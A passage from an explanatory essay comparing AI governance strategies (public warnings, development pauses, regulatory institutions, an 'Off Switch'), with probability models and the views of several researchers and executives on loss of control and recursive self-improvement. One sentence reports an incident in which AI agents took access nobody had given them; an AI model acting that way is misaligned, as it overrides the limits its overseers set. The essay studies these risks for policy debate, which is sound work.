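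Finding out whether development has slowed requires different evidence. METR could repeat its study in 2027 with the same method, but a drop from 1.9 to 1.7 would be well inside the study's current margin of uncertainty. Better evidence would be the start and end dates of each company's large training runs, the amount of compute each run used, and the dates when staff got access to the resulting models. Embedded evaluators could collect this without publishing the technical details.

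The same records from Meta would be a useful comparison because Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Meta did not, the two companies' promises would be a plausible reason. A shortage of chips or electricity would be a more likely explanation if all three slowed down.

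## Is any one strategy enough, and in what order do they work?

In the autumn of 2026, people tried all three strategies within a few weeks, and each did only part of what its supporters wanted. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, and the White House accord gave outside auditors a role but no power to stop anything. The strategies may have fallen short because they depend on one another, or because people relied on the wrong one.

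### What each strategy lacks

The argument for combining them has three premises:

- A warning can make officials willing to act, but they still need rules to apply.
- A pause gives people time, but they still need a plan for using it and a test for ending it.
- An institution can set rules and inspect developers, but somebody has to want it enough to found it, and its staff need time to learn the job.

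If safety depends on will, time and capacity together, no single strategy is enough. That premise is hard to dispute, but will may not have to come from a public warning, or time from a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in the summer of 2026 because of their own incidents, before Coxon spoke. The EU wrote its power to withdraw models into law without a pause.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of enough political will, a 20% chance of a pause that holds and a 40% chance of a competent institution, and that these chances are independent. If safety requires all three, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4.8%. If any one of them is enough, it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6), or about 81%. The table shows how the overall chance changes when campaigners add ten percentage points to one of the three.

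| Where the ten points go | Safety requires all three | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.8% | 80.8% |
| Will | 5.6% | 85.6% |
| Pause | 7.2% | 83.2% |
| Institution | 6.0% | 84.0% |

If safety requires public warning, moratoria and standing institutions all to succeed, campaigners should work on the weakest of the three, because improving one helps only if the other two succeed. If any one of them is enough, campaigners should work on the strongest, because improving one helps only if the other two fail.

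The any-one-is-enough model suits harms that different people can stop separately. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, customers may leave, the company may fix it or a regulator may fine the company. Loss of control is closer to the all-three model, since public alarm does not switch off a model and a halt has to end sometime. But even there, a pause is only necessary if the institution would otherwise be too late. Let *t* be the chance that there is enough time without a pause. The overall chance becomes:

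will × institution × [*t* + (1 − *t*) × pause]

If *t* is 10%, the overall chance is 6.7%, and ten extra points do the most good when added to the pause. If *t* is 50%, the overall chance is 14.4%, and the points do more good when added to the institution. With these numbers, the better choice changes at a *t* of about 17%. Two people can therefore agree about what every strategy does and still disagree about a pause, because one of them expects dangerous AI much sooner. The model also leaves out that ten points may be much harder to gain for one strategy than for another.

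The assumption that the chances are independent is probably wrong too, because a frightening accident would make both a pause and a strong law more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an accident. If it happens, the three chances are 90%, 40% and 70%; if not, they are 30%, 0% and 10%. The averages are the same as before, but the chance of getting all three rises from 4.8% to 12.6%. Most of the opportunity would come just after an accident, so work that has to be finished beforehand, such as drafting a law, is worth more than the averages suggest.

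### A halt first

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, argues for an international halt to frontier AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers can justify confidence in its safety. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause development of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. *A Narrow Path* calls for a 20-year pause.

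Barnett and Scher ask for less in the short term, because they accept that the political will for a halt does not exist. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries stop dangerous AI projects if they later decided to. It would have to work in an emergency, such as a rogue AI system, and support both a short pause and a long moratorium. Governments could build it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

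So these advocates of a halt want part of an institution to come first. Some people who oppose an immediate halt support this too. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blogger has trouble taking this seriously, partly because Anthropic would keep earning billions during a pause. But a government that wants an Off Switch can accept the company's support without trusting its motives.

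### Ordinary institutions and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can manage AI much as it has managed other powerful technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. They also think estimates of AI risk are too poorly grounded to support a cost-benefit analysis, which would rule out most of the calculations people use to argue about a pause.

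They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and limit the harm. Many of the measures they recommend would help whether or not superintelligence arrives, including early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They reject nonproliferation, which they define to include chip export controls, licences for building powerful models and bans on publishing model weights. They think the necessary knowledge is already too widespread, and that concentrating AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

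Licensing AI conflicts with making models freely available, and a compromise would not resolve the conflict. Licences might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power. Freely available models help defenders, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be uncontrollable.

The Hugging Face incident has weakened one of their arguments, which was that any system would prove itself on minor tasks long before people gave it access to important decisions. In that incident, AI agents took access that nobody had given them. The damage was small, though, and limiting damage is the aim of resilience.

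Narayanan and Kapoor's position has also become more specific. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework was correct unless and until there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September he argued that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, was a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time" but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore closer to Amodei than their 2025 essay suggests, since he also opposes a general pause and wants to prevent a closed loop.

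### Pacing within regulation

Amodei has proposed introducing rules in stages. He first called for transparency laws, and in June 2026 he added mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. He reserved stronger measures for a time when AI looked less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

Three months later, before Congress had passed even the testing law, Amodei called for companies to slow down. He said this meant taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. His change of mind is a good reason to doubt any plan that adds stronger measures one at a time as the evidence arrives, because in this case the evidence arrived faster than the laws.

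Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei has to assume competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If alignment depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, a company could follow every rule and still lose control. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies both to copy its safeguards and to race towards superintelligence.

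Karpf supports regulation for a different reason. He expects any new technology to develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation changes which uses are profitable. This argument does not depend on any company being unusually careful, so it would still hold if Anthropic's management changed.

### Pause early, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project published a reply on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes three steps:

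1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race regardless, resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

The main disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

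The AI Futures Project has also modelled how much time some of Amodei's measures would buy.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low.

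By these estimates, the wait that Amodei recommends would gain much less time than the year or two he hopes for. His proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, which it would have to do if the wait were to provide most of the extra time. Lifland supports a wait but wants a longer one. He also agrees with Amodei on risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a power to block training, but would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than rely on disputed judgements about whether a particular model is safe.

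The early pause is the hardest part to put into practice. It requires an American government willing to stop first, and Trump has said he won't put on the brakes. It would also give negotiators very little time. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain failed to agree on a nuclear test ban during a moratorium of nearly three years, and China might close a three-month gap in AI before negotiators had settled who could inspect what. If the Chinese government expected this, it could prolong the talks while it caught up. Still, the US would be risking its lead by stopping first, which would be a sign of sincerity. If China's leaders also fear losing control of AI, that could make an agreement possible.

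### Two comparisons of whole strategies

Barnett and Scher compare their preferred halt with three other futures. In a US national project, the government takes over much of AI development and races to gain control of the technology worldwide. In a light-touch world, private companies keep developing AI with little interference. In the third future, countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Barnett and Scher rate each future on four dangers, including harmful lock-in, in which bad values or a bad government becomes permanent.

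| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt rates best, or ties for best, in every column. But the ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they rate the halt on the assumption that it works. Although they list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, it doesn't affect the ratings. They reject the national project partly because it has to overcome seven challenges, such as staying ahead, avoiding war and preventing an authoritarian takeover. If it had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each one, it would overcome all seven about 21% of the time. A halt would also have to meet several conditions, which lowers its chance of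 success in the same way.

Their list also lacks a middle scenario in which private companies keep developing AI under strict, enforceable rules, which is roughly what the EU is attempting and what Amodei wants. They do say that reality will probably be a mixture.

An earlier comparison, which Barnett and Scher list among the work most similar to their own, includes that middle option under the name cooperative development. In this strategy, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who use their systems to build defences. The alternatives are strategic advantage (a race led by the US or its allies) and a global moratorium. Its aim is to find which strategy would be best for different combinations of alignment difficulty and time left before AI can fully replace a remote worker.

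Cooperative development does best when there are more than 20 years left, or when alignment is easy and there are at least five. With less than five years, a race looks better if alignment is easy or moderately hard, because there is less time to negotiate and more danger from hostile users. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium does best unless the time left is long, since it hardly matters who builds a system that nobody can control. These results assume no initial preference among the three strategies. Someone who thinks a race would lead to war should rate it lower in every scenario.

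The strategies also differ in how easily governments could switch to another. Governments could tighten cooperative rules into a moratorium fairly easily, but would struggle to leave a race, because their rivals would no longer trust them. A failed moratorium might be worse than none, because it could slow the most careful developers more than the others. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% under ordinary regulation, 5% under a moratorium that holds and 30% under one that fails. Attempting a moratorium then lowers the risk only if it has a better than 40% chance of holding.

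The two comparisons classify Amodei differently. One lists Anthropic among the supporters of cooperative development, while Barnett and Scher say they based the national project partly on his writing. Both classifications are reasonable, since he wants common safety rules and also wants to keep advanced chips from China. But he wrote in June that extremely powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted another year or two, and cooperative rules are least effective when time is that short. His plan therefore depends on alignment being manageable and on governments acting much faster than usual.

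Both comparisons treat public warning as a way to win support for the other strategies rather than as a strategy of its own. This fits the argument that warnings build political will but don't set rules.

The next table uses these results and the earlier evidence about races and accidents to compare warnings, pauses and institutions. The rankings are rough judgements.

| If this is true | Ranks higher | Ranks lower | Main reason |
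|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is over 20 years away | Institutions | An immediate pause | Legislators can write rules and correct them |
| It is under 5 years away | A pause | Institutions that need new laws | The laws may come too late |
| Alignment is easy | Institutions | A long pause | Rules can require methods that work |
| Alignment is very hard | A pause | Rules that let training continue | No developer can meet a real safety standard |
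| The leader is far ahead | A national pause | Waiting for a treaty | Rivals need a long time to catch up |
| Rivals are close behind | An international agreement | A long national pause | Stopping alone gives away the lead |
| A clear early accident is likely | An institution that can order a pause | A mass warning campaign | The accident will create much of the will |
| The first clear accident could be the last | Warning officials, and an early pause | A conditional pause | The danger sign may come too late |

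Most people in this debate expect rapid progress, so they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether an accident will provide a useful warning first. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard and expects no such warning has good reason to want an early pause, even though governments favor that option least.

### When the strategies get in each other's way

Supporters of a halt have long complained that moderate proposals undermine them. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, who campaign to stop the development of human-level AI, accused safety researchers of lying by staying silent about privately wanting a halt while publicly endorsing responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. When the two argued for a halt, people told them that most experts disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue. One commenter replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign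 for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That seems right, provided the person admits to preferring $20 when asked.

Radical demands can also help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's aims and tactics. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, but not when only its aims were radical.

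In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey cannot rule out every other cause, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to experiments.

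Neither study concerned AI, and the results may not carry over. Most campaigners for an AI pause have a radical aim but use ordinary tactics, such as letters, bills and lawful protests. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that demanding a ban will make licensing more popular. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that more extreme tactics reduce support for the movement that uses them. The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 66% preferred safety standards to a ban, did not test whether standards would have been less popular if nobody had mentioned a ban.

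Some people who favour a conditional pause oppose mass campaigns for one. They fear that a condition is too complicated for a slogan, so the public would demand a blanket halt. They also worry that companies might replace useful safety research with work that looks good to outsiders, and that a fight between the parties might stop legislators from passing rules they would otherwise have agreed on quietly. The widening gap between Democrats and Republicans in 2026 makes that last worry more plausible. But quiet persuasion had not produced a binding federal law by then, so mass campaigns may have put little at risk.

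Weak rules can block stronger ones by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem. It is hard to tell how often this happens. The transparency laws of 2025 did not stop Anthropic from asking for mandatory testing a year later, or Illinois from adding audits. However, a weak federal law could do lasting damage if it overrode stronger state laws or protected any company that complied with it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes broad federal override and says companies should still be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A weak law without either provision would be much less likely to block a better one.

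Campaigners, officials and researchers also have limited time and money, so a group that spends a year promoting a ban cannot spend that year drafting inspection rules. They can reduce this conflict by starting with work that several strategies need. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions and mark the most important ones for each scenario. Trends in the compute needed for frontier models matter in every scenario, and an emergency response plan matters in most. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are similarly useful to people who want an Off Switch and to people who only want resilience.

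### Which should come first?

In one possible order, warnings alarm the public, governments then pause frontier training, and officials use the time to build a regulator. In the other, officials build the regulator first, and it can order a pause if a danger sign appears.

Suppose a campaign needs 6 months to win enough support for a pause, a basic legal power to halt training takes 12 months to create, and a fully working institution takes 24. Under the first order, governments start building the institution when the pause begins, while under the second they start now.

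| When a dangerous model would appear without a pause | Warning, pause, institution | Institution with a pause in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | No protection | No protection |
| Month 9 | The pause is already in force | No protection |
| Month 18 | The pause lasts 24 months in total | The pause lasts 6 months |
| Month 36 | The same 24-month pause | No pause, and the institution is ready |

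Building the institution first avoids much of the delay if the danger comes late. It also shortens the pause enough that the US might manage it alone, if its true lead is near the top of the recent estimates. A 24-month pause would almost certainly need China's cooperation. But if the danger comes in month 9, only the early pause helps.

Each order also depends on something that may not happen. The early pause needs a campaign that succeeds within months, and in 2026 even a very successful warning led only to a voluntary accord. If the institution is built first, legislators have to give it real powers before the public is frightened, and so far they have mostly given regulators the power to ask for documents. The reserve pause also needs a test that detects the danger in time and an official willing to act on the result.

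Governments could combine the two orders by starting with measures that need little preparation, such as a short waiting period and an emergency power with an expiry date. Meanwhile, officials could hire staff and negotiate with other countries. If an accident then led to political support for a longer pause, governments would already have staff to run it.

A pause held in reserve could still come too late if its trigger is set too high. Proposed triggers include AI that can fully replace human scientists and AI that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had already met its own, lower threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If full automation follows before any working institution has the power to order a pause, governments would have to stop training first and build the institution afterwards, much as Lifland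 recommends, but with less time to negotiate than if they had started early.
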